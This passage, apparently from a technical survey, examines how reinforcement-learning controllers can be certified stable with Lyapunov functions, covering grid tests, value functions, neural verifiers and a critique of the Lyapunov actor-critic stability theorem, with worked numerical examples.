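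Local Lipschitz bounds can also be computed for networks. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute the range of inputs each neuron can receive from a given region. If the range is entirely positive, the neuron's slope is 1, and if it is entirely negative, the slope is 0. For the example network on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, both neurons are always on, so the bound is |10 − 9| = 1, the true value. On a region that includes x = 0, the method doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons switch on together, and the bound returns to 10. In their experiments, the bound approached the exact local slope as the region shrank.

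An adaptive grid uses large cells where v falls quickly and small cells elsewhere. For the halving system with v(x) = |x|, a cell passes if τ is less than |x|/5. A uniform grid that covers all states from 0.01 to 1 on both sides of the target needs about 500 points. An adaptive grid with each cell as large as its position allows needs 24.

This allows fine detail near the target with little computation, but the total computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the d-dimensional version of this system, with v equal to the sum of the absolute values, every cell that touches the region v ≤ 1 must have a radius of at most 0.25 to pass the check. Covering the region therefore takes at least about 4^d cells, or 69 billion for 18 variables, even with the simplest possible dynamics and a perfect model. Refinement also cannot handle a bounce, because no Lipschitz constant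 holds across the jump, however small the cell that contains it.

Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid for larger systems. Richards and colleagues suggest the same and mention formal solvers as an alternative. Neither paper tests these ideas, and Richards and colleagues also experimented only on a pendulum.

### Training for a smaller constant

The designer can also train the policy to have a small Lipschitz constant. The 2017 method does this automatically to some extent, because its training penalty includes L_Δv τ, which rises with L_π. A stricter approach is to cap the norm of every layer, but this limits the product of the norms rather than the Lipschitz constant itself, so it can restrict a deep network far more than necessary. For example, the ten-layer network of Scaman and Virmaux has a true constant of 17, and bringing the product down to 17 would require shrinking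 the network's output more than a thousandfold.

Fazlyab and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 50 hidden neurons, using two methods that make networks less sensitive to small changes in the input. As they strengthened either method, both the Lipschitz constant and the accuracy fell.

The tradeoff is different for a controller than for a classifier, because a controller has to stabilise a system. For example, the system x′ = 1.5x + a moves away from its target without control. The policy a = −kx has L_π = k, so with v(x) = |x| and a perfect model, L_Δv = 1.5(k + 1) + 1.

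| k | Next state | Fall in v, as a share of v | L_Δv | Test succeeds beyond a distance of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.1x | none (v rises) | 3.10 | never |
| 0.6 | 0.9x | 10% | 3.40 | 34τ |
| 1.0 | 0.5x | 50% | 4.00 | 8τ |
| 1.5 | 0 | 100% | 4.75 | 4.75τ |
| 2.0 | −0.5x | 50% | 5.50 | 11τ |

The policy with k = 1.5 is the easiest to certify, although its Lipschitz constant is more than twice that of the policy with k = 0.6. A weak policy has a small margin, but v falls so slowly under it that the test fails in a large area around the target. If the designer limits L_π to less than 0.5, no policy that leaves the system at rest at the target can stabilise it, because the action is too weak to cancel the system's own growth.

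## Can a value function or a neural network serve as a Lyapunov function?

The grid test requires a candidate Lyapunov function. An engineer can often write one down for a pendulum, but for more complicated systems nobody may know a suitable formula. Many researchers therefore take the candidate from the learning process. An agent's value function can qualify if the agent doesn't discount future costs too strongly. A neural network can be positive by construction, but no architecture ensures that its output decreases at every step.

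### Why a value function falls

Suppose the cost ℓ(x) of a step is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and let V(x) be the policy's total future cost. Without discounting, V(x) = ℓ(x) + V(x′), so

V(x′) − V(x) = −ℓ(x).

At each step, the value function V decreases by the cost the agent has just incurred. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this argument in 2017 to justify the value function as a candidate Lyapunov function, although their article prints the inequality backwards. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves the result for any deterministic policy, optimal or not, under conditions on the cost and on V.

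One of these conditions does much of the work. V has to be finite, which is impossible if the system keeps paying a substantial cost forever. With a discount factor γ below 1, V can be finite even when the system never approaches the target. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, start from V(x) = ℓ(x) + γV(x′) and derive

V(x′) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ(x)] / γ.

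V therefore falls only where V(x) < ℓ(x)/(1 − γ), meaning that the discounted cost from x onward is lower than it would be if the cost stayed at ℓ(x) forever. With γ = 0.99, V must be less than 100 times the current cost. If a pendulum's cost depends only on its angle from upright, the cost is zero whenever the pendulum swings through the upright position, and V rises there.

### An optimal policy that doesn't stabilise

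Take the system x′ = 2x + a with cost x² + a². The optimal value function has the form V(x) = px², and the optimal policy is a = −kx, where

p = 1 + 4γp/(1 + γp) and k = 2γp/(1 + γp).

| γ | p | k | Next state | V after one step, as a share of V before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 0.62 | 1.38x | 191% |
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | x | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 1.28 | 0.72x | 52% |
| 0.9 | 4.16 | 1.58 | 0.42x | 18% |
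| 1 | 4.24 | 1.62 | 0.38x | 15% |

At γ = 0.2, the optimal policy makes the system diverge, with the state growing by 38% per step. The undiscounted cost nearly doubles at each step, but its weight falls to a fifth of what it was the step before, so the total discounted cost is only 2.24x². The policy a = −1.5x would halve the state at each step, but its total discounted cost is higher, at 3.42x².

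Agents rarely use discount factors as low as 0.2, but how high the discount factor must be for stability depends on the system. If x′ = 1.005x + a and the cost is x² + 100,000a², the optimal policy for γ = 0.99 still lets the state grow by about 0.19% per step.

### How much discounting is safe?

*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves for general nonlinear systems that the optimal policy brings the state close to the target, with the discount factor as the adjustable parameter. Stronger assumptions give stronger forms of stability. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) restates the 2017 result for linear systems with quadratic costs as a condition that a computer can check.

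The idea is to add a quadratic function W to V. Let V₁ be the optimal value function without discounting, and suppose that for some c > 0, every state and every action satisfy

W(x′) − W(x) ≤ ℓ(x, a) − cV₁(x).

Then V + W falls at every step if γ > 1/(1 + c). Since V is at most V₁, the formula above implies that V changes by at most V₁(x)(1 − γ)/γ − ℓ(x, a). Adding the change in W cancels the cost ℓ(x, a) and leaves at most [(1 − γ)/γ − c]V₁(x), which is negative when γ > 1/(1 + c).

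For the system x′ = 2x + a, this condition requires γ > 0.809, although the system is stable for every γ above 1/3. The best W here is vanishingly small, so it contributes nothing, though W can help when the cost doesn't depend on part of the state. The bound is loose because it replaces V with the larger V₁ and must hold for every action, including a = 0, rather than just the one the policy takes.

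Even an exact check of V can fail to identify a stable system. In an example with two state variables, Gaitsgory and colleagues found that V is a Lyapunov function only for γ above about 0.334, although the policy stabilises the system for γ as low as about 0.311. At γ = 0.334, there is a state from which V rises by roughly 0.1% in one step, even though the system converges.

De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, close this gap for linear systems. They also add a quadratic term to V, but allow it to be negative in some directions, and prove that a suitable term exists exactly when the policy is stable. In their example, an older test based on V alone confirms stability only when the discount factor γ is at least 0.97. The policy is stable for γ above 0.12, unstable between 0.02 and 0.12, and stable again below 0.02, so raising γ slightly can make a stable system unstable.

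A designer can also choose the cost so that V falls. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost that is at least a fixed multiple of a control Lyapunov function, a function that some available action can lower at every state except the target. This cost helps an agent find a better policy, but the designer must already have the kind of function that the value function was meant to provide.

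Discounting also helps by making the value function smoother and reducing the accumulation of errors when the model is wrong, according to *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026). Because a smoother candidate needs a smaller margin in the grid test, a lower γ reduces the required margin, but it also weakens the decrease that the test checks.

### Small errors matter most near the target

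A critic only estimates V. Suppose its error is at most 0.01 at every state. In the example with γ = 1, the true V falls by 3.62x² per step. The errors at the old and new states can together offset up to 0.02 of this fall, so the estimate is certain to fall only where |x| > 0.074. At x = 1, 0.02 is less than 1% of the fall, but at x = 0.05, V falls by only 0.009, so the estimate may rise.

Making the error a hundred times smaller reduces the radius of the unreliable region around the target only tenfold. Stronger discounting widens this region. At γ = 0.34, just above the threshold for stability, V falls by only 0.089x², and the estimate is unreliable up to |x| = 0.47. Ordinary critic training gives an error of 0.01 the same weight wherever it occurs, so it isn't designed to provide the extra accuracy needed near the target. The lowest point of the learned function may not be at the target.

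Errors in the policy have a similar effect. Gaitsgory and colleagues measure how far each action falls short of the optimal one. If the shortfall is at most a small enough fraction of V(x), the system still converges. If the shortfall near the target can be as large as some constant, they can prove only that the system reaches a neighbourhood of the target and stays there.

### A decrease over several steps

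Long and colleagues make two changes to let a learned value function serve as a certificate. They add a neural network, called the residual, that can correct V where it fails to fall. They also replace the one-step decrease with a condition on the next M states:

(1/M)[σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x₀).

The weights σ are non-negative, average at least 1 and may depend on x₀. If V were at least V(x₀) at all M later states, the weighted average would also be at least V(x₀), so V must be lower than V(x₀) at one or more of them. Repeating the argument from such a state gives a sequence of falling values at most M steps apart, though V may rise in between.

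For example, let M = 2 and both weights be 1, and suppose V takes the values 1, 1.5 and 0.4. The average of the last two is 0.95, so the condition holds even though V first rises by half. With fixed weights, the condition also yields an ordinary Lyapunov function. For M = 2 this is V(x₀) + ½σ₂V(x₁), which here falls from 1.75 to 1.70. The several-step condition therefore doesn't extend the range of stable systems that have a certificate, but it allows a simpler V to certify them. (An appendix to the article proposes a similar sum with a smaller weight on V(x₁), which doesn't always work. With a weight of 0.4, the sum in this example rises from 1.60 to 1.66.)

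In the linear example, looking two steps ahead lowers the required discount factor from 0.809 to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to the true threshold of 1/3.

Long and colleagues then tested policies from standard reinforcement learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, a pendulum swing-up like Perkins and Barto's and the swing-up of a pole on a moving cart. They used M = 15 for the pendulum and M = 20 for the cart. They required the weighted average to be at most 98% of V(x₀), and trained the residual and the weights to reduce violations at sampled states.

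The condition held at all 10,000 test states for three pendulum policies and at all 1,000,000 for two cart policies. A third cart policy failed to stabilise the system from some starting states. These random tests don't prove the condition, and they exclude a ball around the target (radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart) because trained policies often settle near the target instead of on it. The article doesn't give the discount factors of these policies, so it's hard to tell how much correction their value functions needed.

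In a separate experiment, Long and colleagues trained small controllers together with their certificates and used a solver to prove the condition over a bounded region. Increasing M from 1 to 3 roughly doubled the certified region for a pendulum, from 42.9 to 89.6 in the article's units. For a path-following vehicle and a drone moving in a vertical plane, the region grew by about 10%.

A larger region of this kind provides weaker safety, because the system may leave the level set for a few steps before it returns. Choosing a small enough c is therefore not enough to keep a robot's joint within its limits, and the solver also has to check the intermediate states.

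### Networks that are positive by construction

Long and colleagues ensure their candidate is positive by taking absolute values and adding 0.01 times the squared distance from the target. Richards and colleagues build this property into the network. Their candidate, the squared length of a network's output, can't be negative, and it is zero only at the target if no layer turns a non-zero input into zero. To ensure this, they give each layer a weight matrix whose upper part is GᵀG + εI, where G is a trainable matrix, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive constant. Multiplying a non-zero vector by this weight matrix never gives zero. The layers have no bias terms, their activation functions are zero only at zero, and no layer can have fewer neurons than the one before it.

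The training adapts the shape of the level sets to the true region of attraction, as a classification problem:

1. Use the grid test to find the largest level set in which the candidate falls.
2. Sample states from a somewhat larger level set and simulate the system from each.
3. Label a state safe if its simulated run ends inside the certified set.
4. Train the network to give safe states values below 1 and the others values above 1, with a penalty wherever the candidate rises at a safe state.
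5. Repeat the grid test on the new candidate.

Richards and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum with a fixed linear controller and a limited motor, using a network with three layers of 64 neurons. After 18 rounds, the certified level set covered most of the true region of attraction and was larger than the sets from a quadratic candidate and a sixth-degree polynomial, though the article shows the gain only in a plot. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the polynomial, because the method that produced it couldn't represent the motor's limit and so optimised the polynomial for a pendulum without one.

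The certified region sometimes shrank during training, usually because the candidate stopped decreasing near the target, where it is almost flat. Richards and colleagues therefore gave the penalty a weight of 1,000 and divided it by the candidate's value, so that violations near the target were penalized more heavily. The procedure also needs a simulator, because some of the states it samples in step 2 lead to a fall.

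Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, use a different positive form for robot arms:

V(x) = xᵀ[L(x)L(x)ᵀ + εI]x.

A neural network outputs the triangular matrix L(x), as in a Cholesky factorisation. V is at least ε times the squared length of x, whatever the network outputs.

A positive function doesn't necessarily decrease as the system evolves. The function x² is positive away from zero under any dynamics, but it falls to a quarter of its value at each step when x′ = 0.5x and quadruples when x′ = 2x. Whether V decreases depends on the dynamics and the policy, so the architecture of V alone can't guarantee it. Richards and colleagues therefore rely on the grid test, while Cirrincione and Fagiolini enforce the decrease with a filter on the robot's actions. The filter makes the smallest change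 to the proposed torque that causes V to fall at a chosen rate, using the same geometry as a-projection. Where the torque has no effect on V, the filter can't help, so V must already be falling fast enough.

The filter also relies on a learned model of the arm. To allow for the model's error, the filter needs a safety margin equal to the largest gradient of V times the largest model error. Cirrincione and Fagiolini estimate that the gradient is at most about 600, so a model error of 0.01 requires a margin of 6. They acknowledge that they bound both quantities only empirically, and that training measures the model's average error, whereas the margin depends on the largest error.

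With any positive margin, the filter also has no solution at the point where V is zero, because the gradient is zero there too and no torque can make V fall. The guarantee with a margin therefore can't extend all the way to that point. In simulation, the tracking error of a two-joint arm dropped by 41% under normal friction, and the learned certificate accounted for most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the method improves control, but it doesn't test the stability bound.

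### Does a suitable network exist?

Training can fail because the optimiser doesn't find a good network or because the chosen architecture can't represent one. Grüne, Sperl and Chatterjee, in *Representation of practical nonsmooth control Lyapunov functions by piecewise affine functions*, address the second possibility for control Lyapunov functions in continuous time. Some systems have no smooth control Lyapunov function. In a standard example, the state can move only along a circle through the target, and at some point the controller has to choose between going clockwise and anticlockwise. The function is not differentiable where that choice changes.

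A ReLU network can represent such creases because it is piecewise linear. Grüne and colleagues assume that, outside a small ball around the target, the system has a control Lyapunov function that is the minimum of finitely many smooth functions. They prove that a piecewise affine function, made of flat pieces, then also works outside the ball. They also show that a ReLU network with at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 1 layers can represent this function, where n is the number of state variables. The bound is three layers for a pendulum and six for a system with 18 variables. The theorem doesn't limit the number of neurons per layer.

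The ball can be as small as the designer likes, but the proof depends on it because the required decrease shrinks to zero at the target, and even a tiny approximation error can exceed it. The theorem also gives no way to find the network. For their example, Grüne and colleagues trained a network to copy a control Lyapunov function they already knew.

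## Can a neural Lyapunov function be proved correct without a grid?

A verifier can prove a neural Lyapunov function correct without a uniform grid if the system is small and the designer knows its equations. A verifier is a program that checks a condition over a whole region, in this case that the function's value falls from every state as the system moves. Published proofs reach at least eight state variables, but at that size the Lyapunov function is a quadratic, and the neural networks control the system and estimate its state from sensor readings.

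### Training on counterexamples

Most methods alternate between training and checking:

1. Train the candidate V, and usually the controller too, to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions at a finite set of states.
2. Search the whole region for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If the search finds such a counterexample, add it to the training set and return to step 1.
4. If the search proves that no counterexample exists, V is a certificate.

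Random tests can't replace the search, because they can miss a narrow fault like the one near 0.1 in the halving system.

Complete searches take a lot of computation, so Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use a search that needs less during training. It starts from random states and follows the gradient towards larger violations. The counterexamples it found were enough to guide the training, but it can miss violations, so they run a complete verifier afterwards.

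The loop may never end, because removing one counterexample can create another. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that training on counterexamples alone never worked for a pole on a cart or a drone in a vertical plane. They therefore first train V to approximate the total future distance from the target, compressed to between 0 and 1. This quantity is an undiscounted value function on a different scale, and it equals 1 at every state from which the system fails to converge. With both stages, every run on the cart produced a certificate.

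A suitable architecture can also rule out some counterexamples in advance. In continuous time, V can't decrease at a point where its gradient is zero, so any such point away from the target violates the decrease condition. *PolarNet* (2026) introduces a network whose gradient is zero only at its minimum.

### Satisfiability solvers

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, used dReal, a solver that looks for values of the variables that satisfy a formula. They gave it the opposite of what they wanted to prove:

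x is outside a small ball around the target, and either V(x) ≤ 0 or V does not fall at x.

If the formula has no solution, V meets its conditions everywhere outside the ball.

dReal makes such problems decidable by using a tolerance δ. For example, it replaces the condition x = 0 with |x| < δ, as *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) explains. The proof still holds, because when dReal returns "no solution", the original problem has no solution either. When dReal does return a state, V may come close to a violation there without reaching one, but adding that state to the training set does no harm.

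For a pendulum, training took 25.5 seconds and the solver 0.6 seconds, and the proof covered all states within a distance of 6 from the target. For a two-link robot with four state variables, training took 6,000 seconds and the solver 458 seconds, and the proof covered only states within 0.5 of the target. For this robot and a six-variable ducted fan, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the Lyapunov conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the solver did not prove the full conditions for these two systems.

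Solvers of this kind are still in use. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) applies one to a candidate that adds a neural network to a quadratic function. But general-purpose solvers make little use of a network's layered structure, which limits the size of the networks they can handle.

### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. ReLU networks fit this form exactly. Suppose a neuron's input p is between −1 and 3. Its output q then satisfies

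q ≥ 0, q ≥ p, q ≤ 3z and q ≤ p + 1 − z,

where z is 0 or 1. If z = 0, these constraints force q to be 0, and if z = 1, they force q to equal p. The solver finds the state where V rises most, or falls least. If V falls even there, it falls everywhere in the region, and if not, that state is the next counterexample.

Dai, Landry and colleagues took this approach in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021). According to Yang and colleagues, the approach handles larger systems than satisfiability solvers do, but the designer has to approximate the dynamics with piecewise linear functions. For a pendulum, straight segments 0.1 radians wide would approximate the sine in the gravity term to within 0.00125. The proof then holds for the approximate pendulum, and it extends to the exact equations only if the designer also accounts for that error.

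Yang and colleagues compared a mixed-integer verifier with bound propagation on the same trained networks. The two methods took about the same time on two-variable systems. On the four-variable cart, the mixed-integer verifier took 448 seconds and bound propagation took 129. On a six-variable aircraft, the times were 1,935 and 217 seconds.

### Bound propagation by hand

Bound propagation computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. We can do this by hand for the halving system, x′ = x + a, with v(x) = |x| and the policy network

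a = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

Suppose x is between 0.4 and 1. The first neuron's output is between 0.4 and 1, and the second neuron's output is 0, so a is between −0.5 and −0.2. Adding the ranges of x and a gives an x′ between −0.1 and 0.8. So v is at least 0.4 before the step and at most 0.8 after it, and the change in v is at most 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. This bound doesn't prove that v decreases, so the verifier splits the range of x in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

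| Range of x | Range of a | Range of x′ | Change in v at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 1.00 | −0.50 to −0.20 | −0.10 to 0.80 | 0.40 | split |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | −0.35 to −0.20 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.10 | split |
| 0.70 to 1.00 | −0.50 to −0.35 | 0.20 to 0.65 | −0.05 | proved |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | −0.275 to −0.20 | 0.125 to 0.35 | −0.05 | proved |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | −0.35 to −0.275 | 0.20 to 0.425 | −0.125 | proved |

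The three pieces cover the whole range, so v falls at every one of its infinitely many states. The first attempt failed because interval arithmetic paired x = 1 with a = −0.2, which the policy outputs only at x = 0.4.

Yang and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which avoids much of this loss by propagating linear functions of x instead of plain ranges. Here it would keep a = −0.5x, so the change in v is −0.5x. This is at most −0.2 on the whole range, so no split is necessary. Linear bounds are still loose for a neuron that can switch on or off within the region. If its input p is between −1 and 3, the best linear upper bound on its output is 0.75(p + 1), which allows 0.75 at p = 0, where the true output is 0. Splitting the region narrows the input range and tightens the bound.

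The procedure resembles an adaptive grid, but the verifier bounds each cell directly instead of adding a Lipschitz margin to a test at one point. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a limit on the second derivative to reduce the number of cells. The error of the resulting bound shrinks with the square of the cell's size, so halving the size cuts the error to about a quarter.

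Yang and colleagues also changed the condition the verifier checks. The new condition is that, for every state x in a chosen box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is still in the box. ρ sets the edge of the certified region, and κ is the fraction by which V must fall. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box and then certified only a level set that fitted inside it. For a system that shrinks both of its variables by 10% per step, with V equal to the squared distance and a box from −1 to 1, the earlier methods certify a circle of area 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square, which has area 4.

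### How large are the systems?

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, report the most extensive results. They train on the verifier's bounds over subregions of the box, rather than on single counterexamples, and split the difficult subregions during training. All their controllers have eight neurons in each hidden layer. The last column of the table is the certified volume divided by the volume of the box.

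| System | State variables | Lyapunov function | Subregions in final check | Time for final check | Share of box certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 2 | network | 14,196 | 2.2 s | 79% |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | quadratic | 134,187 | 5.3 s | 52% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | quadratic | 17,940 | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Aircraft in a vertical plane | 6 | quadratic | 41 million | 16 s | 0.9% |
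| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | quadratic | 154 million | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Drone with a laser scanner | 8 | quadratic | 2.7 billion | 48 min | 0.1% |

The small shares are partly due to geometry, since even the largest ball inside an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it. But the last system's box is also physically small, reaching only 10 centimetres above and below the target height. Four of that system's eight variables describe the drone's height, its tilt and their rates of change. The other four are the errors in the second network's estimates of these.

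Yang and colleagues needed 8.9 hours to verify the same system, and their certified region was 164 times smaller. Much of the improvement comes from preparing for verification during training. At the end of training, at least 94% of the subregions for each system already passed, and the verifier only had to split the rest. When the verifier started from the undivided box for the eight-variable drone, it hadn't finished after 12 hours.

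Proofs for neural Lyapunov functions cover fewer variables. Li and colleagues used a network for V in continuous time and proved that the four-variable cart converges to a small set around the target, which took 21 hours. Their two-variable systems took under 4 seconds each, compared with between 2 minutes and 11 hours for dReal. For the six-variable drone, they proved only that the system never leaves a certain level set, which took 58 hours. These times differ from those of Shi and colleagues for several reasons, including that the verifier must bound the product of V's gradient and the dynamics in continuous time.

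For a drone with 12 variables, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million runs from the proposed region, and every run converged. But a longer gradient search could often still find states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so this V doesn't prove that the controller is stable, although it may well be.

### Random dynamics

When the next state is partly random, V usually can't fall at every step of every run. The certificate is then a supermartingale, meaning its expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value. Proving that the system reaches a target set also requires the expected value to fall by at least a fixed amount at every state outside the set.

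Suppose the halving system is also pushed by 0.1 at each step, in either direction with equal probability, so that x′ = 0.5x ± 0.1. Wherever |x| is above 0.2, the average of |x′| is 0.5|x|, so |x| falls by more than 0.1 on average. From 0.8, the system reaches the set |x| ≤ 0.2 within 8 steps on average. It then stays in that set, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, but it never settles at zero.

With a neural network in place of |x|, the verifier has to bound an expected value over each cell of states. One way is to split the range of the noise into pieces, bound V(x′) on each piece, and add the bounds, weighted by each piece's probability. With ten pieces for each of two noise variables, each cell needs a hundred bounds instead of one. In 2022, Lechner and colleagues used neural supermartingales to verify stability, and in 2025, Badings and colleagues proposed a logarithmic version. *Verifying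 Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the region of attraction to random systems, where convergence may have a probability below 1.

### What the proof covers

Many proofs leave out a small set around the target, and this set isn't always negligible. Chang and colleagues' proof for the two-link robot leaves out a ball of radius 0.1, while the verified region has a radius of only 0.5.

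Excluding a ball around the target can also hide a controller that doesn't keep the system at rest there. If a small offset in the controller turns the halving system into x′ = 0.5x + 0.01, the system settles at 0.02 instead of 0. A check that leaves out |x| ≤ 0.1 still succeeds, because |x| falls everywhere outside that interval. Li and colleagues report that the controller in Chang and colleagues' method can have this fault, and they call the method's convergence guarantee unsound. Later methods remove the offset by subtracting the network's output at the target.

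According to Li and colleagues, the check by Yang and colleagues also leaves out a small rectangle around the target. Li and colleagues instead leave out a level set, V ≤ c₁, and prove that V decreases wherever its value is between c₁ and a larger value c₂. If the system also can't escape through the sides of the box, every run that starts in the larger level set, V ≤ c₂, enters the smaller one and stays there. This guarantee is precise but weaker than convergence to the target.

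A proof also depends on the code that states the problem. Yang and colleagues found an error in a 2023 program by Junlin Wu and colleagues. The program was meant to skip only states where all six variables of an aircraft were below 0.1 in absolute value, but it skipped every state where any one of them was. In a box where each variable runs from −1 to 1, the faulty check covers 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the states instead of almost all of them. With the error corrected, training on this system no longer succeeded.

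Most importantly, the proof applies only to a model of the system. Shi and colleagues assume the dynamics are known and use equations that advance in steps of 0.05 or 0.01 seconds. Yang and colleagues allow uncertainty about the initial state but not about the equations.

A bounded model error is easy to add in principle. If the real next state is within e of the predicted one and V has Lipschitz constant L_v, then

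V(real next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + L_v e.

V therefore decreases wherever it exceeds L_v e/κ, and once below this value it stays there. With L_v = 1, e = 0.001 and κ = 0.1, the real system approaches the level set V ≤ 0.01. With κ = 0.001, that level set grows to V ≤ 1, which may be the entire certified region. The designer also has to keep the predicted state at least a distance e inside the box.

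If the model is itself a neural network, the verifier can propagate bounds through it as it does through the controller. The designer still needs a value of e that holds throughout the region, which brings back the problem of calibrating a learned model. A physics simulator is harder to use, because the verifier needs a formula for every operation between one state and the next.

When the uncertainty is in a few physical quantities, such as a mass, the verifier can treat them as extra variables. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) searches for counterexamples over states and system parameters together. Its first training stage stops once fewer than 1% of the searches find a violation, so that stage alone is not a proof.

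### Certifying a policy after ordinary training

A verifier can in principle check any fixed policy, including one from standard reinforcement learning, but the bounds are often too loose unless the network was trained to be verified. For this reason, Yang and colleagues penalise large weights, and Shi and colleagues train on the bounds directly.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, all the controllers for the cart and the six-variable drone passed a test on simulated runs after the first stage of training, but none passed the formal check or even the gradient search for violations. After further training on counterexamples, every cart controller had a formal proof, and the gradient search found no violations for the drone.

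Long and colleagues tested policies from standard algorithms at random states, and they describe formal verification of such policies as computationally challenging. Their formal proofs are for controllers with eight neurons per layer, trained together with V. In the pendulum proofs, the motor is about eight times as strong as it needs to be to hold the pendulum horizontal. The standard policies had to swing the pendulum up with a motor only a fifth as strong as it would need to be to hold the pendulum horizontal, and Long and colleagues have no formal proof for this task.

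A policy from ordinary reinforcement learning can still be a good starting point for training on counterexamples, and some earlier methods used one. But this training changes the policy, so the designer has to measure its task performance again. Shi and colleagues compare methods mainly by verification time and the size of the certified region, which doesn't show how much performance a policy loses when it is trained to be certifiable.

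## What do actor-critic methods with a Lyapunov critic prove?

Most of these methods make simulated systems more stable without proving stability. The best-known one comes with a theorem whose main condition holds only if the system's long-run cost is already zero, so the theorem can't certify a policy from training data. Methods that keep a trusted controller in reserve have a valid guarantee, but it comes from the reserve controller and would hold even if the critic were badly wrong.

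### A critic trained as a Lyapunov function

A verifier needs the system's equations. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) try to do without them in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*. Their Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC) learns only from recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a cost c and the next state s′. The cost measures the distance from a target or from a reference signal the system has to follow.

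The Lyapunov critic L(s, a) is the squared length of a network's output, like the candidate of Richards and colleagues. Han and colleagues train it to predict either the sum of the costs over the next few steps or the discounted sum of all future costs, although discounting can keep a value function from falling. The policy then has to satisfy a single inequality, averaged over the recorded steps:

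average of [L(s′, a′) − L(s, a) + α₃c] ≤ 0.

Here a′ is the action that the current policy would take at s′, and α₃ is a positive constant, set to 1 in all the experiments. Training enforces this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ of at most 1. A separate constraint keeps the policy's actions somewhat random so the agent continues to explore.

The theorem behind LAC concerns L(s), the average of L(s, a) over the policy's actions at s. It has two main conditions. L(s) must lie between two positive multiples of the cost at every state, and

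average of [L(s′) − L(s)] ≤ −α₃ × average of c,

where both averages are over the system's long-run distribution of states. The conclusion is that the expected cost goes to zero from every starting state in some region. Han and colleagues present the single average as a way to avoid checking infinitely many states.

### What the average can show

The long-run distribution is one that a further step leaves unchanged. If s has this distribution, so does s′, and L(s′) and L(s) therefore have the same average, whatever function L is. The left side of the inequality is zero, and the condition reduces to

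0 ≤ −α₃ × average of c.

Since costs are never negative, the condition holds exactly when the long-run average cost is zero. A designer who could confirm it would already know the theorem's conclusion without needing L.

A test on real data uses runs of finite length, for which the left side need not be zero. When we add up the changes in L along a run of T steps, every value cancels except the first and the last, so the test becomes

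(L(last) − L(first))/T + α₃ × mean cost ≤ 0.

The proof in the 2020 article uses the same cancellation. Multiplying by T shows that a pass means α₃ times the total cost so far is at most the amount by which L has fallen. If this held for every T with the same L, the total cost would be finite and the cost would have to approach zero, much as in the proof of the budget guarantee. A pass at a single T gives no information about later costs.

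Suppose a system's cost starts at 0.1, averages 0.05 over the first 100 steps, and then stays at 0.02 forever. With L = 100c and α₃ = 1, L falls from 10 to 2.

| Steps T | Change in L, divided by T | Mean cost | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.080 | 0.050 | −0.030 | pass |
| 250 | −0.032 | 0.032 | 0 | pass |
| 1,000 | −0.008 | 0.023 | 0.015 | fail |

The system never reaches zero cost, yet it passes a test of 250 steps, the length of a cart-pole run in the LAC experiments. The theorem allows L to be any positive multiple of the cost, and a larger multiple lets the system pass longer tests. With L = 1,000c, it still passes at 3,850 steps.

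The proof has two further problems. It assumes that the probability density of the states stays below a fixed bound, but as a system converges to a target, its states crowd into ever smaller regions and the density there grows without limit. It also treats a positive density at a starting state as a positive probability of starting exactly there, so the argument covers almost every starting state but can miss exceptional ones.

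A LAC policy that keeps exploring when a cart-pole is at its target also can't meet the theorem's condition. The random pushes keep disturbing the cart-pole, so its long-run cost stays above zero.

### Why the multiplier fell to zero

Han and colleagues report that λ reached zero by the end of every training run, and they take this to mean that the stability guarantee is valid. However, λ could not have fallen if the critic had been exact.

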